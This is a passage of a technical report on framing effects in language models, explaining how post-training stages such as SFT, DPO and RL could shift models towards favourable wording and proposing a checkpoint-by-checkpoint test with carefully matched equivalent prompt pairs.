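# Tracing favourable framing through released post-training checkpoints of open language models

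## Framing and the stages of post-training

A framing effect occurs when two descriptions of the same facts lead to different judgements. A surgeon can say that 90% of patients survive an operation, or that 10% die. The two statements are equivalent, but people who hear the first are more willing to accept treatment. Large language models show similar effects. Developers train these models in stages, and a few publish a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model's weights, from the end of each stage. Researchers can therefore present both statements to every checkpoint and look for the stage at which the model starts to respond to them differently, a test that has no counterpart in human psychology.

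The surgeon's two sentences form an *equivalent pair*, one worded favourably and the other unfavourably. Suppose a user asks a model whether to have the operation, quoting the survival figure in one conversation and the death figure in another. The model's *frame sensitivity* is how much its answer changes between the two conversations.

Wording also matters in what a model writes. A model asked for a one-sentence summary of a hospital record of 1,000 operations, with 900 survivors and 100 deaths, could accurately write either "90% survive" or "10% die". Its *favourable-frame rate* is the share of such statements in which it uses the favourable wording. A model with low frame sensitivity can still have a high favourable-frame rate. It might give the same advice whichever figure the user quotes, but write "90% survive" every time it summarizes a record.

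If the record also shows that one survivor in three needed a second operation, a summary that gives the survival rate but omits this fact is true but misleading. This report calls that *selective truth*. It differs from equivalence framing because the fuller summary gives the reader information that the shorter one leaves out. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) draws the same distinction between equivalence framing and "emphasis framing", which highlights some relevant considerations over others, as when a politician presents aid to the poor either as a humanitarian act or as public spending. The review cites a count of 380 framing papers from 1997 to 2007, of which about 60% used emphasis framing and only about 20% used equivalent wordings. To score selective truth, someone has to decide which omitted facts mattered. An equivalent pair requires no such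 judgement, and any difference beyond the ordinary variation between repeated answers comes from the wording.

### From the disease problem to language models

The standard demonstration of framing is a questionnaire from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), which asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that Program A would save 200 people for certain, while Program B offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group, of 155, read the same outcomes described as deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option. Tversky and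 Kahneman attributed the difference to people judging outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, with each further life saved or lost counting for a little less than the one before. On that account, 200 certain survivors look better than a one-in-three chance of 600, and 400 certain deaths look worse than a two-in-three chance of 600.

The two versions may not be strictly equivalent, because "200 people will be saved" says nothing about the other 400. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* notes that the robustness of the classic effect depends on such gaps, although, as its title says, an effect remains when they are filled. The surgeon's percentages don't have this gap, since a 90% survival rate implies a 10% death rate.

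They are also a different kind of frame. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, argued that the mixed results of framing research came from lumping unlike things together, and divided them by what the wording affects:

- *Risky-choice framing* affects willingness to take a risk. The disease problem is the model case.
- *Attribute framing* affects how people rate a single thing, such as an operation with 90% survival or beef that is 80% lean.
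- *Goal framing* affects how persuasive a message is. A leaflet can stress what patients gain by attending a screening or what they lose by staying away.

Of these, goal framing is the weakest candidate for a test of checkpoints. Kühberger reports that meta-analyses find its effects in people very small and mostly insignificant. The two versions of a goal frame also describe different acts (attending and staying away), which makes it harder to check that they are equivalent. Kühberger judges attribute framing robust, though he knew of no meta-analysis that measured the size of its effect.

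Both remaining kinds appear in current models. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models four scenarios modelled on the disease problem, each worded once as gains and once as losses. With no further information, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option 100% of the time under gain wording and 38% under loss wording. Across the six models, the gap ranged from 27 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 79 (Llama 4 Maverick). One scenario was a disease outbreak with 600 lives at risk, and they acknowledge that such a famous problem may well appear in training data. A large gap in that scenario could therefore be partly due to recall.

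Advice about a single course of action is closer to the surgeon's case. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, wrote 240 high-stakes scenarios in medicine, finance, careers and law, and stated the probability either as the chance of success ("60% chance of a favorable outcome") or as the corresponding chance of failure. Seven models had to answer yes, no or uncertain. The answer changed category in 32.4% of the matched cases, but switched between yes and no in only 0.63%. By far the most common change was from "uncertain" under the favourable wording to "no" under the unfavourable one. A test that counts only reversals between yes and no would therefore miss nearly all of the effect. In a smaller follow-up, putting the probability into one standard form reduced changes of category from 34.2% to 6.7%, which is good evidence that the way the probability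 was stated caused them.

Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that responding to wording is often not a mistake. They call two statements logically equivalent if each entails the other, but a listener who hears one of them also learns that the speaker chose it. Let $C$ be a fact that bears on a patient's decision, such as that an operation is safer than most. If surgeons say "90% survive" more often when $C$ is true than when it is false, then by Bayes' rule a patient who hears those words should think $C$ more likely than a patient who hears "10% die".

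This argument makes frame sensitivity somewhat less troubling when the user chooses the frame. A user who writes "10% die" may be worried, so a more cautious tone in reply could be reasonable. A different recommendation is harder to defend, particularly when the wording came from an experimenter's template rather than a worried person. The same argument makes framing more troubling in a model's own statements, because readers will take "90% survive" as a sign that the writer thinks well of the operation. If a model writes that way regardless of what the record contains, readers have no basis for that conclusion, even though every sentence they read is true.

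### What each stage optimizes

The first stage of training produces a *base model*, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. It continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with "What is the capital of Germany?" *Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant, typically through supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimization, then reinforcement learning. In this report, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$.

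**Supervised fine-tuning** (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with example answers, which nowadays come mostly from other models. It minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it, $|y|$ the number of tokens in the answer, $y_t$ the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. This is the loss of pretraining, except that the sum skips the tokens of the prompt. Minimizing it makes the example answers more probable token by token, and that includes their turns of phrase. If the examples say "90% survive" wherever they might have said "10% die", the model will tend to do likewise.

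**Preference optimization** works from comparisons. For each prompt, a person or another model has marked one of two answers as the better. In the original method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, which assigns a score $r(x,y)$ to each answer so that the probability of a rater choosing $y_c$ over $y_r$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. They then train the language model to maximize

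$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ supplies the prompts and the model generates the answers $y$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\left(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)$ over the model's own answers, and it grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

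This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) exploits it. Solve the equation for $r$, put the result into the formula for the rater's choice, and $Z(x)$ cancels, because it depends only on the prompt. No separate reward model is left to train. Let $h_\theta(x,y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of an answer. With $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one, DPO minimizes the average, over all the pairs in the dataset, of the loss

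$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_c) - h_\theta(x,y_r)\big]\Big)$$

The DPO loss depends only on the gap in probability between the chosen and rejected answers, relative to the reference model, and it falls as that gap widens in favour of the chosen answer. As Lambert explains, both answers can become less probable as long as the rejected one drops further, and the lost probability may then go to answers that appear nowhere in the data. A stage of DPO can therefore change a model's wording in ways that no rater chose.

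**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards** (RLVR) keeps the reward objective but replaces the learned score with a check of whether the output is correct, made with a program or against an answer key. In the simplest version, $r(x,y)$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Developers use RLVR mainly for mathematics and code. Lambert notes that many recent reasoning models are also trained without the penalty ($\beta = 0$), which lets the model move far from its starting point.

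### The case against the preference stage

Lambert describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style, and the choice between "90% survive" and "10% die" is as pure a case of style as one could find. The mathematics gives a further reason for suspicion. Let $y^+$ and $y^-$ be two answers that differ only in using the favourable or the unfavourable wording. Dividing the exact solution for one by that for the other and taking logarithms gives

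$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y^+\mid x)}{\pi^*(y^-\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)}{\beta}$$

Suppose that raters choose the favourable wording 55% of the time, a preference too slight for them to notice. This corresponds to a reward difference of $\log(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the log-odds shift by 2, so a model that used the two wordings equally often before this stage would now use the favourable one about 88% of the time. This calculation shows how a small preference can grow, but it doesn't predict the behaviour of any actual model, because real training stops short of the exact solution and real pairs of answers differ in more than a single phrase. It also assumes that raters prefer the favourable wording, which would need evidence. Under RLVR, a checker that accepts both wordings gives them the same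 reward, so the last term is zero and the objective favours neither. The wording can still change as a side effect, since all of a model's answers depend on the same weights.

Research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to put agreement with the user above the truth, has added to the suspicion. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) repeats the usual explanation that annotators in RLHF may favour agreeable answers. But that explanation concerns a different behaviour, which is easy to confuse with this one because both are described as "framing". In that paper the word means the way a user puts a claim, and the measure is whether the model abandons a correct factual answer in response. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) uses it for the difference between asking a question and making an assertion, and describes a benchmark, BrokenMath, that counts a model as sycophantic if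 it accepts a false premise in a proof. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) likewise includes cases in which a model carries on as if the user's premise were true. All of these tests depend on something the user believes or presupposes, whereas an equivalent pair only states the same fact in two ways. A model could reject every false premise and still advise differently on 90% survival and 10% mortality, so a sycophancy score cannot replace a framing test.

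Other parts of training may also contribute. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* also reports that instruction tuning (SFT) often amplifies sycophancy. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin et al. (2024) tested 20 models for 30 human biases, including framing, and found every bias in at least some of the models. They thought it likely that such biases enter through training, and named human-written data, human-defined instructions and RLHF as possible routes. Comparing different models cannot show which of these is responsible. Zhang et al. found that GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation in 63% of cases and Qwen3-VL-235B in 22%, but the two models differ in size, pretraining data and all later training. Testing one finished model cannot separate the routes either, because its behaviour reflects every stage of training at once.

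Successive checkpoints of a single model share their pretraining and every stage up to the one being tested. If frame sensitivity is already high after SFT and does not change after DPO, then preference training, the usual explanation, did not cause it. If it rises sharply between those two checkpoints, the cause lies in the preference stage and could be the objective, the data or the models that wrote the answers. This comparison requires intermediate weights, which most developers do not release.

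## Which open models publish their intermediate checkpoints, and what changes between them

Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, studied whether models reply in the dialect the user writes in, but for popular families such as Qwen and DeepSeek they could compare only the base model and the finished assistant. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, had the same problem when he tested how well six base models and their post-trained versions tell human writing from AI writing. The answers were less accurate on average after post-training, but only two of the models had a checkpoint from each stage, so he could trace the change to SFT only in those two.

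Kou and colleagues found ten *lineages* with public checkpoints from every post-training stage. A lineage is a series of checkpoints in which each stage of training starts from the previous checkpoint. Four of the ten are OLMo 2 models (1B, 7B, 13B and 32B parameters). The others are OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 3.1 32B, Tülu 3 8B, two sizes of Tülu 2, and Zephyr 7B. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built all of them except Zephyr. Ai2 reuses prompts and methods from one family to the next, so agreement among the ten lineages is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent replications.

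A few other developers publish checkpoints. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested cooperation in repeated games on seven lineages, including SmolLM2 1.7B, InternLM2 7B, DeepSeekMath 7B and Nemotron-Cascade 8B. It compared each lineage's base model, SFT checkpoint and a later checkpoint labelled "Aligned". Some lineages reach the "Aligned" checkpoint through DPO and others through reinforcement learning, so an average over the seven cannot isolate the effect of preference optimization.

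SmolLM3, a 3B model from Hugging Face, has a preference stage but no reinforcement learning, as *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), Ai2's report on its newest model family, notes. The paper also counts the Swiss model Apertus among the *fully open* releases, which publish training data as well as weights. The table compares the families that are easiest to document. A *teacher model* is one whose outputs are used to train another model.

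| Lineage | Post-training stages, in order | Public data | Teachers for the SFT answers | Preference pairs | What scores the RL stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (on Llama 3.1) | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Post-training only | Several, including GPT models | Answers from a pool of models, judged by GPT-4o | Automatic checks |
| OLMo 2 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | All stages | Several, including GPT models | As for Tülu 3 | Automatic checks, mainly of mathematics |
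| OLMo 3 Think | SFT, DPO, RL | All stages | QwQ-32B, DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B preferred to Qwen3-0.6B | Automatic checks; a model judge for chat |
| OLMo 3 Instruct | Think SFT, Instruct SFT, DPO, RL | All stages | As for Think, then GPT-4.1 and other GPT models | Qwen3 pairs, GPT-judged pairs, multi-turn pairs | Automatic checks; a model judge for chat |
| OLMo 3 RL-Zero | RL only | All stages | None | None | Depends on the variant |
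| Instella-MoE | SFT, DPO, distillation from an RL-trained expert | All stages | OLMo 3 Think data plus NVIDIA's Nemotron sets | OLMo 3 Think pairs | Automatic checks for the expert; two teachers for the final model |

OLMo 3's post-training has several branches. The Think models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both start from the same Think SFT checkpoint, while the RL-Zero models start from the base model.

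### OLMo 3 7B Instruct, step by step

The Instruct branch is the closest to an ordinary assistant, and its history shows how much can change between two neighbouring checkpoints.

Ai2 trained the 7B base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and finally on 50 billion tokens of long documents. The second phase included instructions and reasoning traces to prepare the model for post-training. Because the base checkpoint was already trained on assistant-style text, any frame sensitivity it shows can't be attributed to human writing on the web alone.

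The next stage, Think SFT, used about 2.27 million examples. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, wrote most of the answers in mathematics, code and precise instruction following, while DeepSeek R1 wrote the answers to chat and safety prompts. Only about 4% of the examples came from the two general chat collections, WildChat and OpenAssistant, where questions about surgery would be most likely to appear. Ai2 filtered out answers that named other developers, repeated themselves excessively or reflected Chinese political values, but these filters would not remove a habit of favourable framing such as "90% survive".

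The checkpoint from this stage is a weighted average of two training runs with different learning rates. Averaging is a common way to get a better model, but it means neither run passed through these exact weights.

**Instruct SFT.** Ai2 then fine-tuned the Think SFT checkpoint on another 2.15 million examples, without reasoning traces. WildChat's share rose to 14%. The developers replaced answers from older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from GPT-4.1, and used several GPT models to write about 230,000 examples of tool use. This stage therefore changed which models supplied the training answers, as well as whether those answers included reasoning.

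Starting Instruct SFT from the Think checkpoint instead of the base model raised the average over ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8. Ettinger and colleagues found that the resulting model still gave short answers with no remnants of reasoning traces, so the extra stage is easy to overlook. COOPSHIFT, for instance, compares the OLMo 3 7B base model directly with the Instruct SFT checkpoint. The difference between those two checkpoints reflects more than four million examples from two groups of teachers. A framing study should also test the Think SFT checkpoint and report two *stage contrasts*, each being the difference between the checkpoints before and after one stage.

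**DPO.** The preference data cover about 260,000 prompts and combine three kinds of pair. For most, Ai2 did not ask anyone which answer was better, or used a model to decide:

- In *delta-learning pairs*, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The label depends only on which model wrote the answer.
- In *GPT-judged pairs*, several models answered each prompt and GPT-4.1 scored the results. Ai2 made sure that weak models took part, and used the worst answer as the rejected one.
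- *Multi-turn pairs*, for 10,000 prompts, extend a conversation artificially and differ only in the last reply. Either GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 or the two Qwen3 models wrote the chosen and rejected versions.

After this stage the model went through reinforcement learning, which is described below. The DPO data come first here because delta-learning pairs do not fit the usual explanation based on raters' preferences.

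### Preferences without a rater

The idea behind delta learning is that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even when neither is better than what it already writes. Ettinger and colleagues demonstrated this on a development version of the 7B Think model, which averaged 70.3 on a set of benchmarks. Further SFT on the Qwen3-32B answers lowered the average to 64.5, whereas DPO on the same answers, paired with those of the 0.6B model, raised it to 72.9.

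The same logic applies to wording. Suppose that the large model uses the favourable wording in a share $p$ of its answers and the small model in a share $q$, and that each chooses its wording independently. Among the pairs in which the two wordings differ, the log-odds that the chosen answer has the favourable one are

$$\log\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Suppose the large model uses the favourable wording 30% of the time ($p = 0.3$) and the small model 20% ($q = 0.2$). Both usually write "10% die", but when their wordings differ, the chosen answer says "90% survive" 63% of the time. If a model starts out using each wording half the time, SFT on the chosen answers would pull its favourable-frame rate down towards 30%, while training on the pairs would push it up. The upward push requires only that the large model use the favourable wording more often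 than the small one, even if it uses it rarely and no rater prefers it.

It is an open question whether Qwen3-32B does so, and a difference of a few words may matter little between two models so unequal in ability. But there is good evidence that models trained on such pairs pick up incidental habits. Larger models tend to write longer answers, and Ettinger and colleagues observed that the trained models often learned to be long-winded as well as competent. In a fifth of the unfiltered delta-learning pairs, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. Ai2 responded by limiting the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data, but differences in framing are harder to notice and count.

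The GPT-judged pairs are closer to the standard account, except that a model replaces the human raters. Ai2 found that the contrast between answers mattered here too. Its first attempt to modernize the OLMo 2 pipeline, with GPT-4.1 as the judge and newer models writing the answers, did no better than the old data (a benchmark average of 55.4 against 55.5). The developers suspected that the answers had all become too good to differ in useful ways. Adding weak models and rejecting the worst answer raised the average to 57.4. Delta-learning pairs alone reached 57.6, and the two sources together reached 60.4. The released DPO checkpoint therefore reflects both the judge's preferences and the difference between two Qwen models, and comparing the checkpoints from before and after DPO can't separate the two effects.

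Human taste also influenced Ai2's choice of DPO checkpoint. Ai2 trained many candidates with different learning rates and amounts of data, then ran "vibe tests", in which staff read the answers to a set of questions. They almost always preferred the shorter and more direct model. If readers also prefer answers that put things favourably, this selection could have raised the favourable-frame rate even if the training data were neutral. There's no evidence that it did, but the released checkpoints were selected, so they aren't a random sample of what the recipe produces.

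### What scores the RL stage

The argument that reinforcement learning should not change framing depends on a checker that gives both wordings the same reward. OLMo 3 only partly meets that condition. Its Instruct RL data contain about 172,000 prompts, of which 64,000 are mathematics, 38,000 are precise instruction following and 20,000 are code. For these, a program compares the answer with a key, checks that it obeys the stated constraints or runs it against test cases. The remaining 50,000 prompts, or 29%, are general chat, for which a language model scores each answer from 0 to 1. This judge sees a reference answer for some prompts and only the response for others.

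The judge is Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode switched off, the same model that wrote the chosen answers in the delta-learning pairs. Its tendencies can therefore affect the trained model through those answers during DPO and through its judgments during RL.

The algorithm does not need the judge to have a strong preference. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training raises or lowers the probability of each according to its *advantage*

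$$A_i = r(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r(x,y_j)$$

where $G$ is the number of answers in the group. If the judge gives 0.82 to an answer that says "90% survive" and the group averages 0.80, that answer has an advantage of 0.02. The push is small, but it can add up over many prompts if the judge is consistent. Ai2 also left out the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In mathematics, by contrast, a group of correct answers that differ only in phrasing teaches the model nothing, because Ai2 discards any group in which every answer earns the same reward.

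Ai2 ran Instruct RL from two DPO candidates, one with the best benchmark average and one that scored slightly lower but did better in the vibe test, and then chose among the results. Before treating the published DPO and RL checkpoints as consecutive stages, a researcher should confirm that the RL run started from that DPO checkpoint. If it didn't, the contrast between them also includes the difference between two DPO runs.

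Benchmarks give a rough idea of what each stage changed. On AlpacaEval 2, where a model compares chat answers and the score is adjusted for length, the 7B Instruct model scored 21.8 after SFT, 43.3 after DPO and 40.9 after RL. Its score on the MATH benchmark rose at each stage, from 65.1 to 79.6 to 87.3. Judging by AlpacaEval, the way the model talks changed far more during DPO than during RL. AlpacaEval does not measure framing, though, and a model can become much more pleasant to read without changing how it states a survival rate, for example.

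### Checkpoints from inside a stage

A checkpoint saved partway through a stage is especially useful because the data, teachers and objective stay the same as training continues. Ai2 publishes intermediate checkpoints from base model training. The best-documented post-training example is the 32B Think model, which Ai2 released as OLMo 3 Think after 750 steps of RL, then as OLMo 3.1 Think after continuing the same run to 2,300 steps.

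The extra steps raised the model's score on IFBench, a test of precise instruction following, from 47.6 to 68.1, and lowered its AlpacaEval score from 74.2 to 69.1. If frame sensitivity also changed between these two checkpoints, the cause could not be a new dataset or teacher, because neither was introduced. But the run used rewards from both automatic checks and a chat judge, so the comparison would not show which kind of reward was responsible.

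### A second model trained on the same pairs

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fully open model from AMD with 16 billion parameters, of which about 2.8 billion are active for each token. AMD trained it from scratch and released six checkpoints, one for each major stage from pretraining to the final Think model. Its post-training borrows heavily from OLMo 3. SFT uses the OLMo 3 7B Think data plus about 660,000 examples in mathematics, programming and science, and DPO uses OLMo 3's delta-learning pairs.

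The two models are therefore useful to compare, since they went through DPO on the same dataset despite having different architectures and pretraining. AMD evaluated both in the same way. On IFEval, which tests whether answers obey instructions about format, Instella-MoE fell from 81.5 to 77.1 during DPO and OLMo 3 7B Think fell from 81.9 to 77.3. These losses are so similar that the shared preference pairs probably caused both. On AlpacaEval, however, Instella-MoE gained 5.9 points while OLMo 3 lost 1.5. The same preference data can evidently change one behaviour similarly in both models and another in opposite directions, so a framing result from one model may not hold for the other.

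A change in behaviour after DPO need not come from the preference pairs if other parts of the training setup are still adjusting the model. Instella-MoE, a sparse model, selects 6 of 64 sub-networks, called experts, for each token, and during earlier training a balancing mechanism keeps the load even among them. When AMD left this mechanism on during DPO, the top-ranked expert changed for 54% of tokens and benchmark scores fell below those of the SFT model. With the mechanism off, as in the released checkpoint, the top-ranked expert changed for 5% of tokens.

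The last stage is unusual. AMD first trained an expert model on instruction following, using automatic checks, but this model became worse at mathematics. The developers then went back to the DPO checkpoint and trained it to imitate two teachers on its own answers. For instruction-following prompts the teacher was the new expert, and for all other prompts it was the DPO checkpoint itself. The advantage of each token $y_t$ was

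$$A_t = \log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

On ordinary prompts the student starts identical to its teacher, so this difference begins near zero, and training later moves the student back toward the teacher whenever it drifts. The final stage therefore trains the model to keep whatever framing habits it had after DPO. If those habits change anyway, the likely source is the instruction-following half of the training, whose effects would have spread to other prompts. The release does not include the expert, so nobody outside AMD can check whether it had picked up the same habits.

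### Choosing lineages for a framing study

OLMo 3 7B Instruct is the best place to start. It answers without a long chain of reasoning, so the prompt's wording affects the answer more directly, and it is small enough to run thousands of equivalent pairs on every checkpoint. The study should include the base model, Think SFT, Instruct SFT, DPO and the final RL model. Instruct SFT and the next stage of the Think branch both start from Think SFT, so testing Think SFT once provides a baseline for both.

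OLMo 2 is a good second choice because its training history is simpler. Its SFT starts from the base model, a GPT judge ranked the answers in its preference data, and its RL rewards come from automatic checks. It also comes in four sizes, and the smallest, 1B, is small enough to retrain easily. Kou and colleagues, for example, reran DPO from its released SFT checkpoint with extra preference pairs of their own. If framing shifted during DPO in OLMo 2 but not in OLMo 3, possible causes would include differences in how the preference pairs were made, in the base models and in the SFT data. Tülu 3 uses a similar recipe on a Llama base, so it would help show whether an OLMo 2 result depends on the base model.

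The mathematics and code versions of RL-Zero are the best available checkpoints for studying reinforcement learning by itself. Ai2 trained them directly from the base model with automatic rewards, so neither preference pairs nor a chat judge could have affected them. However, they were not trained to hold an ordinary conversation. They may answer a question about surgery poorly under either wording, so the test would need a response format that they can produce. The general-chat and mixed versions do not offer the same control because their training used the model judge.

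Public training data are as useful here as the checkpoints. Kou and colleagues searched the preference data for dialect and found it in only 0.81% of the prompts for OLMo 2 7B and 0.64% of those for Tülu 3. A similar search could collect every statement of a survival, success or failure rate in the OLMo 3 pairs and count how often the chosen and rejected answers use the favourable wording. Researchers could then estimate $p$ and $q$ directly and predict the direction of any change during DPO before running any checkpoints.

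## Building a framing test that every checkpoint can take

Researchers can count phrases in the preference data to predict how a stage of training will change a model's wording. To test that prediction, they need questions that a base model, a reasoning model and a finished assistant can all answer, each worded in two ways that state exactly the same facts. Such pairs are harder to write than they look, and several published tests include some that are not equivalent.

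### Writing equivalent pairs

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, had five models choose a coach's tactics with two minutes left in a championship game. All three options had the same expected value. The models chose the most cautious tactic 89% of the time when the scenario was framed as gains, and the riskiest 86% of the time when it was framed as losses. But the team was tied in the gain version and 15 points behind in the loss version. A team that far behind has good reason to gamble, so the wording may have had little to do with the result.

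The safest pairs give complementary probabilities of a single event, such as 60% alive and 40% dead 30 days after an operation. Both figures must refer to the same patients and the same period. "60% survive the operation" and "40% die within a year" look like a pair but describe different outcomes. The wording should leave out "only", "as many as" and similar phrases, because they add an opinion about the figure.

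Pairs built on negation need more care. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 ethical dilemmas and had them agree or disagree with a proposal ("He should rob the store") or its negation ("He should not rob the store"). As they point out, these sentences are contraries, which can't both be true but can both be false. Both are false if the act is permissible but not required, so a model can reject both without contradicting itself. The strict negation is "It is not the case that he should rob the store", which hardly anyone would write. Everyday opposites can also both be false. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, paired "Is X safe for Y?" with "Is X dangerous for Y?", although many treatments are neither especially safe nor especially dangerous.

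It is better to negate the outcome and keep the question the same. "There is a 60% chance that the treatment will work" and "There is a 40% chance that it will not work" give the same odds, and the same question about what to do can follow either one.

Elkins and Chun also offer a check for models that tend to agree or disagree with everything. Let $p_0$ be the share of "should" proposals that a model agrees with and $p_1$ the share of "should not" proposals. If every answer reflects a view for or against the act, $p_0 + p_1 = 1$. For the four small open-weight models in the study, the sum was 0.46. They rejected about three-quarters of the proposals in either wording, so much of their apparent inconsistency came from a tendency to disagree. These models had 1 to 4 billion parameters, about the size of the smaller released lineages. A framing test for checkpoints should therefore include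 some reversed questions, such as "Should the patient decline the operation?", to detect the same tendency.

### The "at least" objection

Even complementary figures may not mean the same thing to a reader. People often use a number as a minimum. Someone who says "I have £10" when a friend asks for a loan may well have more. In the disease problem, "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" can mean that at least 400 will die. On those readings, the certain option saves 200 or more people in the first version and 200 or fewer in the second, so someone can consistently accept it in the first and reject it in the second.

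Payne cites work by Mandel in which the classic effect largely disappears after allowing for how people interpret the numbers. But *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* still found an effect after the missing quantities were filled in. The objection probably accounts for part of the human effect but not all of it. It applies to language models too, because they learned from text in which people use numbers this way.

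To fix this, each version should state both quantities, and the two versions should still differ in wording. One can read "200 people will be saved and the other 400 will not be saved", and the other "400 people will die and the other 200 will not die". A shorter alternative is to give a single figure and add "exactly". Percentages need the same treatment, since "a 60% chance" can also mean "at least 60%".

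A third wording that states both outcomes, such as "Of 100 patients, 60 survive and 40 die", provides a neutral baseline. If a model answers "uncertain" to the baseline and to the favourable wording but "no" to the unfavourable one, the unfavourable wording is responsible for the change. Comparing only the favourable and unfavourable wordings could not show this. One outcome has to come first even in the baseline, so half of the baseline prompts should begin with the deaths.

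### FRAMEBENCH-HPS

FRAMEBENCH-HPS, the benchmark of high-stakes advice by Zhang and colleagues, is the best existing template for such a test. GPT-5 wrote 288 candidate scenarios, and the researchers selected and refined 240 of them. Each scenario appears in three wordings at each of four probabilities of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%), for a total of 2,880 prompts. One health item reads "There is a 60% chance that it will lead to a positive health outcome", and its counterpart gives a 40% chance that it will not. The rest of the prompt stays the same, including the final question, "What should I do?"

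A program confirmed that the probabilities in each pair were exact complements. Two annotators then read all the pairs to check that both versions had the same decision, outcome, facts and consequences, and added no further hint of how good or bad the situation was. The team revised any scenario that failed and reviewed it again. A checkpoint study should copy this procedure, because a flawed pair would produce a difference at every checkpoint and look like a stable framing effect.

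The benchmark's third wording, "The estimated probability of a positive outcome is 60%", is less useful as a baseline because it still mentions only the favourable side. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and treat comparisons with it as secondary.

The headline result is that the seven models changed their recommendation between the favourable and unfavourable wordings in 2,153 of 6,644 complete groups (32.4%). A complete group is one model, scenario and probability for which all three wordings produced a valid answer. Of the changes, 1,301 went from "uncertain" to "no" and 681 from "yes" to "uncertain".

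The size of the effect depended on the odds of success. The models also rated the risk of each action from 1 to 5, and the unfavourable wording raised this rating by 0.54 when the chance of success was 20% but by only 0.11 when it was 80%. The surgeon's 90% survival rate is above that range, so a test that used only this figure could miss an effect that is obvious at lower odds.

The models' ratings of their own answers are a weaker basis for measurement. Three people rated 140 pairs of responses without knowing which wording had produced each answer. They rated answers to the unfavourable wording as presenting more risk (3.51 against 3.24 out of 5) and giving more direct advice (3.55 against 3.23). The models' risk scores correlated with the human risk ratings at 0.70, but their scores for how strongly they supported a course of action correlated with the human directness ratings at only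 0.31.

### Separating the effect of wording from noise

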